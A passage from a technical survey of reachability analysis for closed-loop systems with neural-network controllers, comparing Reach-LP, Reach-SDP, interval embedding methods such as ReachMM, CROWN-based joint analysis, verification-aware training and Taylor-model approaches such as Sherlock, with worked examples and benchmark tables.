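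If the network is linear on X, with π(x) = Kx, its two affine bounds coincide. Reach-LP then gives the radii |A + BK|r, the formula for a coupled analysis in the previous section. Otherwise, the excess in direction d is at most |dB| times the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds. The computed face therefore approaches the exact one as the gap closes, whereas in a decoupled analysis an excess can remain even when the bounds on the network are exact.

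The same calculation can include bounded noise. Noise in the plant's motion adds its worst-case value to the constant term. With sensor noise, the network receives a slightly wrong state, so CROWN's bounds must hold on a larger set, and the constant term must also include the worst-case effect of the measurement error on the action.

### The running example with three different slopes

In the running example, the neurons are h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(−x), and the action is u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. For X = [−1, 1], the input of each neuron lies in [−1, 1], so both can switch. With a lower slope of s, CROWN's lines are

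sx ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and −sx ≤ h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

For the upper bound on u, the negative weight on h₁ calls for its lower line and the positive weight on h₂ for its upper line. The lower bound uses the other two lines. Together they give

−(0.25 + 0.5s)x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −(0.25 + 0.5s)x + 0.25.

Adding x to the upper bound gives x' ≤ (0.75 − 0.5s)x + 0.25. This bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5s. By symmetry, the next set is [−(1 − 0.5s), 1 − 0.5s]. The table compares three slopes and shows what a decoupled analysis would compute from the same lines.

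| Lower slope s | Bounds on the action | Implied output range | Next set, decoupled | Next set, Reach-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25x ± 0.25 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 | −0.5x ± 0.25 | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−1.75, 1.75] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| 1 | −0.75x ± 0.25 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

The true output range and the true next set are both [−0.5, 0.5]. With slope 0, CROWN finds the output range exactly, but Reach-LP's next set is twice as wide as the true one, the worst result of the three relaxations. With slope 1, the next set is exact, although the output range is twice as wide as the true one.

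This happens because the slope changes where the bounds are tight. The upper and lower bounds are 0.5 apart at every state, whatever the slope. With slope 0, the upper bound meets the controller at x = −1, where the action is largest, so the output range is exact. But the largest next state comes from x = 1, where the controller applies −0.5 and the upper bound is 0. With slope 1, the upper bound meets the controller at x = 1 and is loose at x = −1. This doesn't raise the bound on the largest next state, because a run that starts at −1 stays well below 0.5 even with the excess.

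The choice of slope s has a large effect because each step multiplies the radius by 1 − 0.5s. With slope 0, the computed set stays at [−1, 1]. After five steps, the radius falls to 0.24 with slope 0.5 and to the correct 0.031 with slope 1. Even slope 0 gives a much tighter set than the decoupled analysis, whose radius reaches 7.59 by then with the exact output range.

No slope is best for every plant. If the plant were x' = u, the next state would equal the action, and slope 0 would give the exact set. If it were x' = 0.5x + u, the controller would cancel the state, and the next state would always be zero. Slope 0.5 is best in that case, but the computed set is still [−0.25, 0.25], because two lines cannot match the bends of both neurons at once.

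CROWN's rule gives both neurons slope 1 for the symmetric set [−1, 1], but only because the set extends equally far on both sides of zero. For the set [−1, 0.9], it gives h₁ slope 0 and h₂ slope 1. Reach-LP then computes [−0.5, 0.9], although the true next set is [−0.5, 0.45]. In the following step, the slopes swap and only the upper end halves. The computed set therefore halves every two steps, while the true set halves every step. With slope 1 for both neurons, Reach-LP would have computed the true set at every step.

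α-CROWN, a common refinement of CROWN, solves this problem only if its optimization includes the plant. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes α-CROWN as using gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest bound on a function of the network's output. In the running example, the search ends at slope 0 if that function is the action and at slope 1 if it is the bound on the next state.

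### The double-integrator experiment

Everett and colleagues tested Reach-LP on the double integrator. Their controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each, trained on 2,420 state-action pairs to imitate a model predictive controller that plans ten steps ahead. They computed reachable sets for five steps with six methods, two of which analyse the network and the plant separately.

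The error is measured against the smallest box around the states sampled from many simulated runs. It equals the area of the computed set divided by the area of this box, minus one. An exact result would have an error of about zero, and an error of 1 means that the computed set has twice the area of the box.

| Method | Keeps the state-action relation within a step | Error | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
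| Decoupled CROWN | No | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| Simulation-guided intervals | No | 70,218 | 0.888 |
| Reach-LP | Yes | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-LP, starting set cut into 16 cells | Yes | 34 | 0.263 |
| Reach-SDP | Yes | 207 | 42.57 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set cut into 16 cells | Yes | 12 | 670.26 |

Everett and colleagues use the name "CL-CROWN", short for closed-loop CROWN, for both the decoupled baseline and the algorithm behind Reach-LP. In the table, "decoupled CROWN" refers to the baseline.

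The comparison between decoupled CROWN and Reach-LP is the most informative, because both use the same relaxation of the network. They differ only in whether the plant step uses the range of the action or the affine bounds, yet the error of decoupled CROWN is about 400 times larger. Part of this gap arises because the decoupled sets grow, so CROWN has to bound the network over a larger region, where its linear bounds are looser. This effect also results from losing the relation between state and action in earlier steps.

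Simulation-guided intervals, the method of Xiang and colleagues from the previous section, use more computation to bound the output range. Their error is one ninth that of decoupled CROWN, but still 44 times that of Reach-LP.

Keeping the relation between state and action also took no extra time, since Reach-LP calls CROWN as often as the decoupled method does and adds only a few matrix products. Reach-LP was slightly faster than decoupled CROWN. Coupled methods don't deserve their reputation for being slow when the plant is linear and the bounds are affine.

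An error of 1,590 is still large. In two dimensions, it means the computed box is on average about 40 times as wide as the sampled one in each coordinate. This is partly because the controller drives the true set towards a single point, so a small absolute error becomes a large relative one. Cutting the starting set into 16 cells reduces the average width ratio to about 6, but takes roughly 16 times the computation.

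The ratios depend on the details of the experiment. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), an earlier conference paper, reports nearly the same test with an error of 848 for Reach-LP and 206 for Reach-SDP, a ratio of about four instead of nearly eight. The paper also tests whether each method can prove that the system reaches a small square around zero while avoiding an unsafe region. Without splitting, Reach-SDP succeeded but Reach-LP did not, while both methods succeeded with 16 cells.

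### Reach-SDP, a tighter and slower alternative

Reach-SDP keeps the relation between state and action in a different way. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, describe each ReLU by constraints instead of two lines. If z is the input and y the output, then y = relu(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy.

The last condition requires y to be either 0 or z, and the first two determine which. Hu and colleagues add constraints that link pairs of neurons, using the fact that the output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does. The state and the outputs of all neurons form one vector, so every constraint refers to the same state, and the action cannot vary independently of it.

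Finding the farthest next state exactly under these constraints would be too hard, so Reach-SDP multiplies each constraint by a weight, adds them up, and searches for weights that prove a bound on the next state. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose unknowns form matrices that must satisfy a sign condition. Reach-SDP solves one such program for each face and minimizes the bound on the next state directly, so the weights are adapted to the plant and the face. CROWN's standard rule instead sets its slopes using only each neuron's interval.

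In their own double-integrator test, Hu and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and enclosed each reachable set in a polytope with eight faces. They proved that every run starting with a position in [2.5, 3] and a velocity in [−0.25, 0.25] ends with both values within 0.25 of zero after six steps.

The disadvantage of Reach-SDP is its runtime. Its matrices grow with the number of neurons, and by the runtimes in the table, it took about 2,500 times as long as Reach-LP. (Everett and colleagues give the factor as 4,000, which does not match their own runtimes.) They also tried networks with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons. With ten layers, Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP stayed below 0.75 seconds for every network. Reach-LP with 16 cells had a sixth of the error of unsplit Reach-SDP and took less than a hundredth of the time. So for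 small state spaces, running a loose method many times can be better than running a tight method once.

Reach-LP also works on plants with many state variables, as long as it does not have to split them. Everett and colleagues applied it to a linear model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three actions. It computed the reachable sets in about 25 seconds.

### Large sets and action limits

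CROWN's lines become looser as the set of states grows. If a neuron's input lies in [−r, r], the upper line is r/2 too high at zero. A larger set of states also allows more neurons to switch between active and inactive, and each of them adds a gap. Loose bounds then produce a larger next set, which can make the bounds looser still in the following step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) notes that all methods of this type deteriorate considerably for large initial sets.

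On a set where no neuron can switch, the bounds are exact. In the running example this holds on [0.5, 1], where h₁ is always on and h₂ always off, so Reach-LP finds the correct next set with any slope. This is the main reason cutting the starting set helped so much in the experiment. Small sets are not always enough, though, because a neuron that switches exactly at the state to which the controller steers the system can still switch within the set, however small the set is. With slope 0, the computed set in the running example never shrinks, even if it starts at [−0.001, 0.001].

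Limits on the action cause another loss. Most motors and brakes have a maximum force, so the real action is the network's output cut off at a lower and an upper limit. This cut-off is neither linear nor convex, and the conference version of Reach-LP could handle only one of the two limits for each face. The later version borrows a device from Hu and colleagues, who write the cut-off as two extra ReLU layers at the end of the network. For the controller −0.5x with limits of ±0.25, these layers compute

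v = −0.25 + relu(−0.5x + 0.25), u = 0.25 − relu(0.25 − v).

The first ReLU keeps the action from falling below −0.25, and the second keeps it from rising above 0.25. The formula is exact for every state, but CROWN must enclose two more ReLUs between lines. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the sets larger. They recommend a lower slope of zero for the two extra neurons, so that the bounds never allow an action beyond the limits.

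That recommendation can entirely remove the relation between state and action. With a flat lower line, the lower bound on the second ReLU's output is zero, which gives u ≤ 0.25 at every state. The flat line for the first ReLU similarly gives u ≥ −0.25 at every state. When u can reach both limits within the current set, the affine bounds are therefore constants, and Reach-LP becomes a decoupled analysis. For the plant x' = x + u and X = [−1, 1], it computes [−1.25, 1.25], while the true next set is [−0.75, 0.75].

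With slope 1 for the two extra neurons, the upper bound is u ≤ −0.375x + 0.125. At x = −1 it allows an action of 0.5, twice the limit, but at x = 1 it gives the correct value, −0.25. The next set is then exactly [−0.75, 0.75]. As in the running example, the slope that gives the tightest range of actions does not give the tightest next set. Both computed sets are valid enclosures, so when it is unclear which slope is better, a tool could compute both sets and keep their intersection.

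### A new start at every step

Reach-LP preserves the relation between state and action only within a step. After each step, it stores the result as a box or a polytope. Trapiello and colleagues point out that this breaks the dependencies from one sample to the next.

This would do no harm if the stored set were exact, because the next state depends only on the current one. But boxes introduce the wrapping effect, which stopped the coupled boxes from shrinking in the previous section's linear double integrator. Reach-LP with boxes would produce the same sequence of boxes there, even though its affine bounds are exact for a linear controller.

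Everett and colleagues compared polytopes with 4, 8 and 35 faces and found that those with more faces fit the true set more closely, while computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces. The user has to choose the directions of the faces in advance, and good directions are hard to find when there are many state variables. CROWN also needs a box or another simple ball around the polytope before it can bound the network, so its affine bounds must also hold in the parts of that ball outside the polytope.

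Everett and colleagues list the build-up of error over many steps as an open problem. They suggest computing the reachable set several steps ahead directly as a function of the starting state, instead of enclosing the set after each step. This would preserve the relation between state and action across those steps, but the expression to bound would contain a copy of the network for each step, each with its own ReLUs to relax.

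## Affine bounds with nonlinear and continuous-time plants

Reach-LP's substitution works because a linear plant has constant coefficients, so the choice of affine bound is fixed in advance and the result is again affine in x. Most plants lack this property. In a common model of a car, one position coordinate changes at the rate v cos(φ + b), where v is the speed, φ the heading and b an angle that depends on the steering. The effect of steering on position varies with speed and heading, and it can change sign within the current set. Substituting an affine bound on the steering angle puts that bound inside a cosine multiplied by v, and maximizing the resulting expression is no longer a linear program.

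In continuous time, the equation dx/dt = f(x, u) gives a rate of change instead of a next state, so the tool also has to turn bounds on rates into bounds on states.

A tool can keep the relation between state and action for such plants in two main ways. It can replace A and B with bounds on the plant's derivatives, or enclose each operation in the plant between two lines, as CROWN does with neurons. Jafarpour and colleagues developed the derivative-based method, which they call interaction-aware interval analysis. It works in continuous time and describes sets as boxes.

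### One trajectory that bounds all the others

An inclusion function for f takes a box and returns an interval for each output of f. These intervals must contain the value of f at every point of the box. The simplest kind, a natural inclusion function, replaces every operation in the formula for f with its interval version. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents npinterval, a package that automates this by adding intervals as a data type to numpy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays.

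Other inclusion functions use bounds on the derivatives of f. As the box shrinks, the amount by which they overestimate the range generally falls with the square of the box's width, while for a natural inclusion function it falls only in proportion to the width. On a box of a given size, either kind can be tighter. Jafarpour and colleagues give examples in which x₁ and x₂ range over [−0.1, 0.1]. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, a derivative-based function gives the exact range, [−0.18, 0.22], and the natural one gives [−0.22, 0.22]. For (x₁ + x₂)², the natural function gives the exact range, [0, 0.04], and the derivative-based one gives [−0.12, 0.16].

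To follow a box through time, let a and b be the vectors of its lower and upper ends. A trajectory can leave the box only through one of its faces. The upper end b_i therefore has to rise only as fast as x_i can rise on the face where x_i = b_i, and the same holds for the lower end:

da_i/dt = lower bound on f_i over the face x_i = a_i,
db_i/dt = upper bound on f_i over the face x_i = b_i.

This system, called the embedding system, has twice as many variables as the plant but no uncertainty, so a single starting point gives a single trajectory. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the box [a(t), b(t)] along this trajectory contains every trajectory of the original system that starts in the initial box, even with bounded disturbances. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), which uses such boxes while a robot plans its path, reports that finding them takes about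 twice as much computation as simulating the system once.

The theorem applies to the exact solution of the embedding system. ReachMM, the toolbox of Jafarpour and colleagues, approximates that solution with Euler's method. The 2023 version of npinterval also ignores rounding errors. A strict proof would have to bound both the error from Euler's method and the rounding errors.

### Three ways to include the controller

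The embedding system needs an inclusion function for the closed loop f(x, π(x)). Jafarpour and colleagues compare three constructions on a small linear example:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

For a box centred at zero with radii r₁ and r₂, the first radius changes at the rate −2r₁ + r₂ in all three constructions, because the action does not appear in the first equation. The constructions differ in the rate at which r₂ changes. On the upper face, x₂ equals r₂ and x₁ can take any value in [−r₁, r₁].

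The decoupled construction uses the controller's range over the whole box, so u can be as large as 3r₁ + 3r₂. The rate of r₂ is then r₁ − 2r₂ + 3r₁ + 3r₂ = 4r₁ + r₂. This bound pairs the upper face with an action that the controller takes only on the lower face.

The interconnection-based construction bounds the controller separately on each face. On the upper face, u = −3x₁ − 3r₂, which is at most 3r₁ − 3r₂, and the rate becomes 4r₁ − 5r₂. This captures how the action responds to x₂, but it treats the x₁ in the plant and the x₁ in the controller as independent.

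The interaction-based construction substitutes the controller into the plant before computing any bounds. The second equation becomes dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 5x₂, and r₂ changes at the rate 2r₁ − 5r₂.

Each construction gives a linear system for the radii. The system's largest eigenvalue k is the long-run growth rate, so after t seconds the radii have changed by a factor of roughly e^(kt).

| Construction | Rate of r₂ | Long-run growth rate k | Factor per second |
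|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 4r₁ + r₂ | 2 | 7.4 |
| Interconnection-based | 4r₁ − 5r₂ | −1 | 0.37 |
| Interaction-based | 2r₁ − 5r₂ | −1.44 | 0.24 |
| True system | (not a box) | −3 | 0.05 |

Even without a controller, this plant is stable, with a long-run rate of −1, yet the decoupled boxes grow. The interconnection-based boxes shrink only as fast as they would with the controller switched off. The remaining gap between −1.44 and −3 comes from the wrapping effect.

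For a linear plant, suppose the affine bounds on the network have a common slope, Cx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Cx + α. One state variable influences the rate of another directly, with coefficient a from A, and through the controller, with coefficient b from BC. The interconnection-based radii grow with |a| + |b|. The interaction-based radii grow with |a + b|, where a + b is an entry of A + BC, so influences of opposite sign partly or fully cancel. In the example, x₁ influences dx₂/dt with a = 1 and b = −3, so |a| + |b| = 4 and |a + b| = 2. A variable's influence on its own rate is the same in both constructions because that variable has a fixed value on the face.

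Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for linear plants, the interaction-based box lies inside the interconnection-based box at all times. They also show that the interaction-based formula is the same as Reach-LP's formula for boxes. The containment theorem does not extend to nonlinear plants.

### Replacing A and B by bounds on derivatives

For a nonlinear plant, the Jacobian of f takes the place of A and B. Its two parts, J_x and J_u, are the matrices of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state and the action. Both vary from point to point, so the method computes an interval for each entry that contains all its values over the box.

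1. CROWN computes affine bounds on the network over the current box, which also give a range of actions.
2. Interval arithmetic bounds J_x and J_u over the box and that range.
3. By the mean value theorem, f(x, u) differs from its value at a reference point by J_x times the change in state plus J_u times the change in action, for some values of J_x and J_u within the bounds.
4. The method replaces the action by its affine bounds and collects the terms in x, whose coefficient becomes J_x + J_u C.

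This last expression is A + BC with intervals in place of the constant matrices. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the same expression to look for boxes that the system never leaves.

Jafarpour and colleagues place the reference point at a corner of the box. From the lowest corner, every state variable can only increase, so the largest possible derivative gives the upper bound and the smallest gives the lower bound. An expansion around the centre must allow for changes in both directions. The method can also repeat the calculation from several corners and intersect the results.

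Suppose the rate of x₂ contains the sum sin(x₁) + u, with u = −0.5x₁ and x₁ in [−1, 1]. Bounding the two terms separately gives ±0.84 for the sine and ±0.5 for the action, so ±1.34 for the sum. The derivative of the sine lies between 0.54 and 1, and adding the controller's slope of −0.5 gives the sum a derivative between 0.04 and 0.5. The sum therefore increases with x₁, and its extremes are at the ends of the interval. Expansions from the two ends give the exact range, ±0.34.

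All of this assumes the controller responds continuously. Jafarpour and colleagues write that the interconnection-based construction extends easily to a controller that holds its action between samples, while the interaction-based one needs an extra error bound.

### Experiments with ReachMM

The first experiment uses the car model, which has four state variables. A ReLU controller with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the car around a circular obstacle. Over 1.5 seconds, the decoupled analysis was the fastest, but its bounds were loose. The interconnection-based construction gave tighter bounds and took only slightly longer. The interaction-based construction was clearly slower, and its bounds were tighter still at first but lost accuracy over time. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to the Jacobian bounds, which widen as the box grows.

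Two changes helped. The first is to intersect the interaction-based and interconnection-based bounds, which is always at least as tight as using either alone. The second is to move from the corner to the target point one variable at a time, so that each derivative needs a bound only on the part of the box where the later variables are still at the corner. The second change made the interaction-based sets much tighter with almost no extra computation.

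For the double integrator, ReachMM took 1.8 seconds to enclose the final set in an area of 0.0099, and Reach-LP with 16 cells took 3.1 seconds for an area of 0.010. In shorter runs, ReachMM reached an area of 0.062 in 0.10 seconds, and Reach-LP with four cells reached 0.15 in 0.21 seconds. Both methods use the same formula for linear plants, so ReachMM's advantage cannot come from a better relation between state and action. ReachMM splits boxes adaptively when they become too wide, while this version of Reach-LP cuts the starting set into equal cells.

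The largest experiment involves a platoon of vehicles moving in a plane, each with four state variables. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons drives the leader, and each of the other vehicles follows the one ahead using a conventional tracking rule. The table gives the time in seconds to compute reachable sets for 1.5 seconds of driving. The tools POLAR and JuliaReach describe the plant's motion with Taylor models.

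| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach ran on an easier version of the problem, without disturbances or limits on the acceleration, and still took far longer on large platoons. The interaction-based sets were tighter than the interconnection-based ones, but took 19 times as long to compute with 50 vehicles. The table compares only runtimes, so it doesn't show how much looser ReachMM's sets are than those of the other two tools. The experiment also tests a large plant more than a large neural feedback loop, because the only network has four inputs however long the platoon is.

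ReachMM had mixed results on competition problems. It verified the car-following problem in 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.4 for POLAR and 0.26 for JuliaReach. It took 5.6 seconds on a version of Tora, compared with 0.14 for POLAR and 0.69 for JuliaReach, and required both constructions, four corners and two extra variables. It also verified a spacecraft-docking problem, but none of the other problems in the 2022 competition, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to long time horizons and the build-up of error.

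Extra variables address the weakness of the box shape. If x₂ lies in [0.5, 1] and a separate calculation shows that x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 1], then x₁ cannot exceed 0.5, even if its own interval extends further. Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, automate this refinement. They prove that adding a variable never loosens the result of a refinement step, and they avoid the linear programs that the tightest refinement would need. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, made the method faster by rebuilding the interval tools to run in parallel on graphics processors. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate controllers designed around an explicit safety condition,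 then applies the embedding system.

### Running CROWN through plant and controller together

CROWN can bound any computation graph, not just a neural network, as long as each operation in the graph has a lower and an upper linear bound. A computation graph is a formula broken down into elementary operations. A tool can therefore write f(x, π(x)) as one graph and use CROWN to bound the next state. Li and colleagues describe this approach for discrete-time systems. For a sine, the linear bounds are tangents and chords, as for tanh. For a product xy, with x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], they are the McCormick bounds, two planes below the product and two above. One of the upper planes is cx + by − bc.

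The backward pass starts at the next state and follows every path back to the current one. In the running example, x' = x + u, one path leads directly to x with coefficient 1, and the others pass through the neurons. Like Reach-LP, CROWN adds the coefficients from all paths before it maximizes. Because the graph outputs the next state, α-CROWN also tunes its slopes to tighten the bounds on the next state instead of the action.

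The two methods can give very different results for the same plant. The table gives results for the earlier sum sin(x₁) + u with u = −0.5x₁. The CROWN results use lines that pass through one end of the sine's graph and are tangent to it further along.

| Range of x₁ | True range | Sine and action bounded separately | Jacobian bounds from both ends | CROWN on the whole expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
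| [−1, 1] | ±0.34 | ±1.34 | ±0.34 | ±0.42 |
| [−3, 3] | ±1.36 | ±2.50 | ±4.36 | ±1.36 |

On the small interval, the Jacobian bounds are exact. On the large one, the slope of the sine ranges from −0.99 to 1, and the Jacobian method uses the worst slope over the entire interval. Its bounds are then looser than those obtained by bounding the two terms separately, so the theorem for linear plants cannot hold in general. CROWN's lines instead enclose the values of the sine, which always lie in [−1, 1].

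If the bounds are still too loose, Li and colleagues split the box, preferably along the variable with the largest product of coefficient and width. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

A tool can also put several time steps into one graph, as Everett and colleagues suggested. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compared this approach with their own tool, DiffReach, using a neural network as the plant model. Over ten steps, CROWN's joint analysis gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

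DiffReach extends the approach to continuous time. It forces CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so together they form a linear function plus an error interval, which is a Taylor model of degree one. The plant analysis uses the same format, so the tool never converts a set to a box between the network and plant analyses. To hold the action constant between samples, DiffReach adds it to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero.

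Shen and Chou also tested immrax on the equations of motion of a quadrotor. It ran slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95 per cent of its computed sets grew without bound. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach took 0.2 seconds for 100 time steps, and its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled runs. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, making the horizon five times as long raised the median volume ratio between computed and sampled sets from 1.9 to 18.6. The 18.6 figure excludes runs whose sets became infinite, which were 42 per cent of the total until Shen and Chou split the starting sets.

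Some planners linearize a model around a nominal point and need to bound the resulting error. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) derives such an error bound from CROWN's affine bounds, but the result can be loose because CROWN's slopes are not derivatives. In the running example with lower slope 0, CROWN's bounds on the action are −0.25x ± 0.25, while the true linearization is −0.5x. Subtracting this linearization leaves 0.25x ± 0.25, an apparent error of up to 0.5 on [−1, 1], although the true error is zero.

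### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same actions and have very different CROWN bounds. The running example's controller has two neurons that switch at zero, so its bounds are 0.5 apart on [−1, 1]. The network u = −0.5 relu(x + 10) + 5 gives the same actions on that set, but its only neuron doesn't switch there, so its CROWN bounds are exact. Training can favour networks like the second one.

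*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) runs CROWN on the composed loop, one time step at a time, in every training iteration. Each bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to shrink the computed sets. The loss rewards sets that approach and overlap the goal, and penalizes sets that touch obstacles or have a large volume.

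The test used a unicycle model with three state variables, whose controller sets the speed and the turning rate. With a network controller that had hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, the unicycle reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of the computed sets touched either of the two obstacles. With a purely affine controller, the sampled runs also avoided the obstacles, but the computed sets did not, so they did not prove that the unicycle would always avoid them.

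In a separate test, they trained two unicycle controllers that differed only in the weight on the volume penalty, 4 or 0.05. The larger weight made the computed sets much tighter, and so the controller easier to verify, but barely changed the sampled runs. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables, whose computed sets avoided two obstacles for 20 steps.

An earlier method estimated the effect of each weight by changing the weights slightly and repeating the analysis. Training a controller for a standard two-variable oscillator took 188 seconds with that method and 45 seconds with the new one. Shen and Chou trained controllers with a similar penalty on the width of DiffReach's sets and got much tighter sets with only slightly worse tracking.

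Chaudhury and colleagues point out that a penalty does not guarantee that the trained controller satisfies the specification. The final network therefore needs its own verification. The advantage of training with the penalty is that a fast, loose method may be enough for this step.

### What first-order relations miss

An affine relation describes how the action changes in proportion to the state, but it cannot represent curvature. The resulting loss is greatest when the plant's dynamics multiply state and action, as when the effect of steering depends on speed.

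If u = −0.5x and x lies in [−1, 1], the product xu equals −0.5x² and lies in [−0.5, 0]. Plain interval multiplication, which ignores the relation between x and u, gives [−0.5, 0.5]. With Jacobian bounds, the derivative with respect to x is u, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the derivative with respect to u is x, which lies in [−1, 1]. The combined coefficient, J_x + J_u C, then lies in [−1, 1], and an expansion around zero puts the product in [−1, 1], which is twice as wide as the plain interval result. The McCormick bounds give the correct minimum, −0.5, but either upper plane alone allows values up to 1.5, and the average of the two still allows 0.5.

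The loss is much smaller on small sets. On [−r, r], the Jacobian method bounds the product by ±r², which is ±0.01 for r = 0.1. Splitting the set therefore works well when there are few state variables. A polynomial of degree two would represent −0.5x² exactly, without splitting.

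## Replacing the whole controller with a polynomial

On a box of states, a tool can replace the network with one polynomial in the state, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The plant analysis can then use nonlinear as well as linear relations between state and action. Two methods from 2019, ReachNN and the closed-loop version of Sherlock, take this approach and use Taylor models to combine the controller with the plant.

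### Arithmetic with Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on a domain D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval, such that

f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D.

The interval I is the remainder. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds their polynomials and adds their remainders. To multiply (p, I) by (q, J), it expands the product:

(p + I)(q + J) = pq + pJ + qI + IJ.

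The term pq becomes the new polynomial. The other three terms go into the new remainder, with p and q replaced by intervals that contain their values on D. Repeated multiplication would produce longer and longer polynomials, so tools set a maximum degree and add the range of all higher-degree terms to the remainder.

Suppose that x lies in [−1, 1] and the action is −0.5x with an error of at most 0.1. The Taylor model of the action is (−0.5x, [−0.1, 0.1]), and that of the state is (x, [0, 0]). Their sum and product are

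x + u = 0.5x + [−0.1, 0.1] and xu = −0.5x² + [−0.1, 0.1].

The product therefore lies in [−0.6, 0.1]. With a maximum degree of 1, the term −0.5x² moves into the remainder, which gives the same interval but loses the relation to x. If the plant next adds 0.5x², the squares cancel with degree 2 and the result is [−0.1, 0.1], but with degree 1 the result is [−0.6, 0.6].

### Enclosing a range and enclosing a function

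For the running example on [−1, 1], (0, [−0.5, 0.5]) and (−0.5x, [0, 0]) are both valid Taylor models of the controller, and both have the range [−0.5, 0.5]. The first allows any action in that range at any state, while the second specifies the action for each state. Adding the state to the action therefore gives [−1.5, 1.5] with the first model and the correct range, [−0.5, 0.5], with the second.

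Most Taylor models of real controllers fall between these extremes. The polynomial ties the action to the state, while the remainder acts like a disturbance that can take any value in its range at any state. A fit is therefore more useful when the polynomial accounts for more of the variation in the action.

Taylor models can also preserve relations over several steps. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes the current state by a polynomial in the starting state, x₀. Substituting this polynomial into the controller's polynomial expresses the action in terms of x₀ too. Reach-LP, by contrast, stores a new set after each step and loses the connection to x₀.

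The remainders do not have this advantage. Suppose the controller in the running example is −0.5x ± 0.01. After one step, the state is 0.5x₀ ± 0.01, so the next action is −0.25x₀ ± 0.015. Their sum is 0.25x₀ ± 0.025. The polynomials partly cancel, but the remainders add up, even though part of the error in the action comes from the error in the state and should cancel with it. At each step, the radius of the remainder grows by a factor of 1.5, as in a decoupled analysis, plus 0.01. After five steps, the computed set has a radius of about 0.16, far below the decoupled 7.59, but after ten steps the remainder alone exceeds 1. Flow*, which both methods use to analyze the plant, has an option that slows this growth by storing old remainders together with the linear maps applied to them, instead of turning them into new intervals at every step.

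### Sherlock: regression with a proven error bound

Sherlock was originally a tool for computing a network's output range. In the closed-loop version by Dutta and colleagues, each control step has four stages.

1. The tool samples states from a box around the current set, runs the network on them, and fits a polynomial to the results by least squares.
2. It computes an interval that contains the difference between the network and the polynomial at every state in the box.
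3. It substitutes the Taylor model of the current state into the polynomial and adds the interval, which gives a Taylor model of the action.
4. Flow* computes the plant's motion under that action until the next control step.

The second stage is the hardest. The samples cannot bound the error, because it may be larger between them. Computing the largest error directly would require optimizing over the ReLUs' on-off patterns and a nonlinear polynomial at the same time, which Dutta and colleagues found too hard for existing solvers even with tiny networks.

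Sherlock therefore first approximates the polynomial by linear pieces, each valid on its own box. It starts from the tangent plane at some point and enlarges the box around that point for as long as the plane stays within a chosen tolerance of the polynomial. A mixed-integer linear program then bounds the difference between the network and these pieces, using binary variables to select the state of each ReLU and the active piece. The error between the network and the polynomial is at most this bound plus the tolerance.

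This procedure does not have to relax the ReLUs. In the running example, regression returns −0.5x and the optimization can prove that the error is zero, while CROWN's bounds on the same controller are 0.5 apart.

For Tora, the benchmark with a rotating mass, Dutta and colleagues give the polynomial for a starting box that is 0.1 wide in each coordinate:

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

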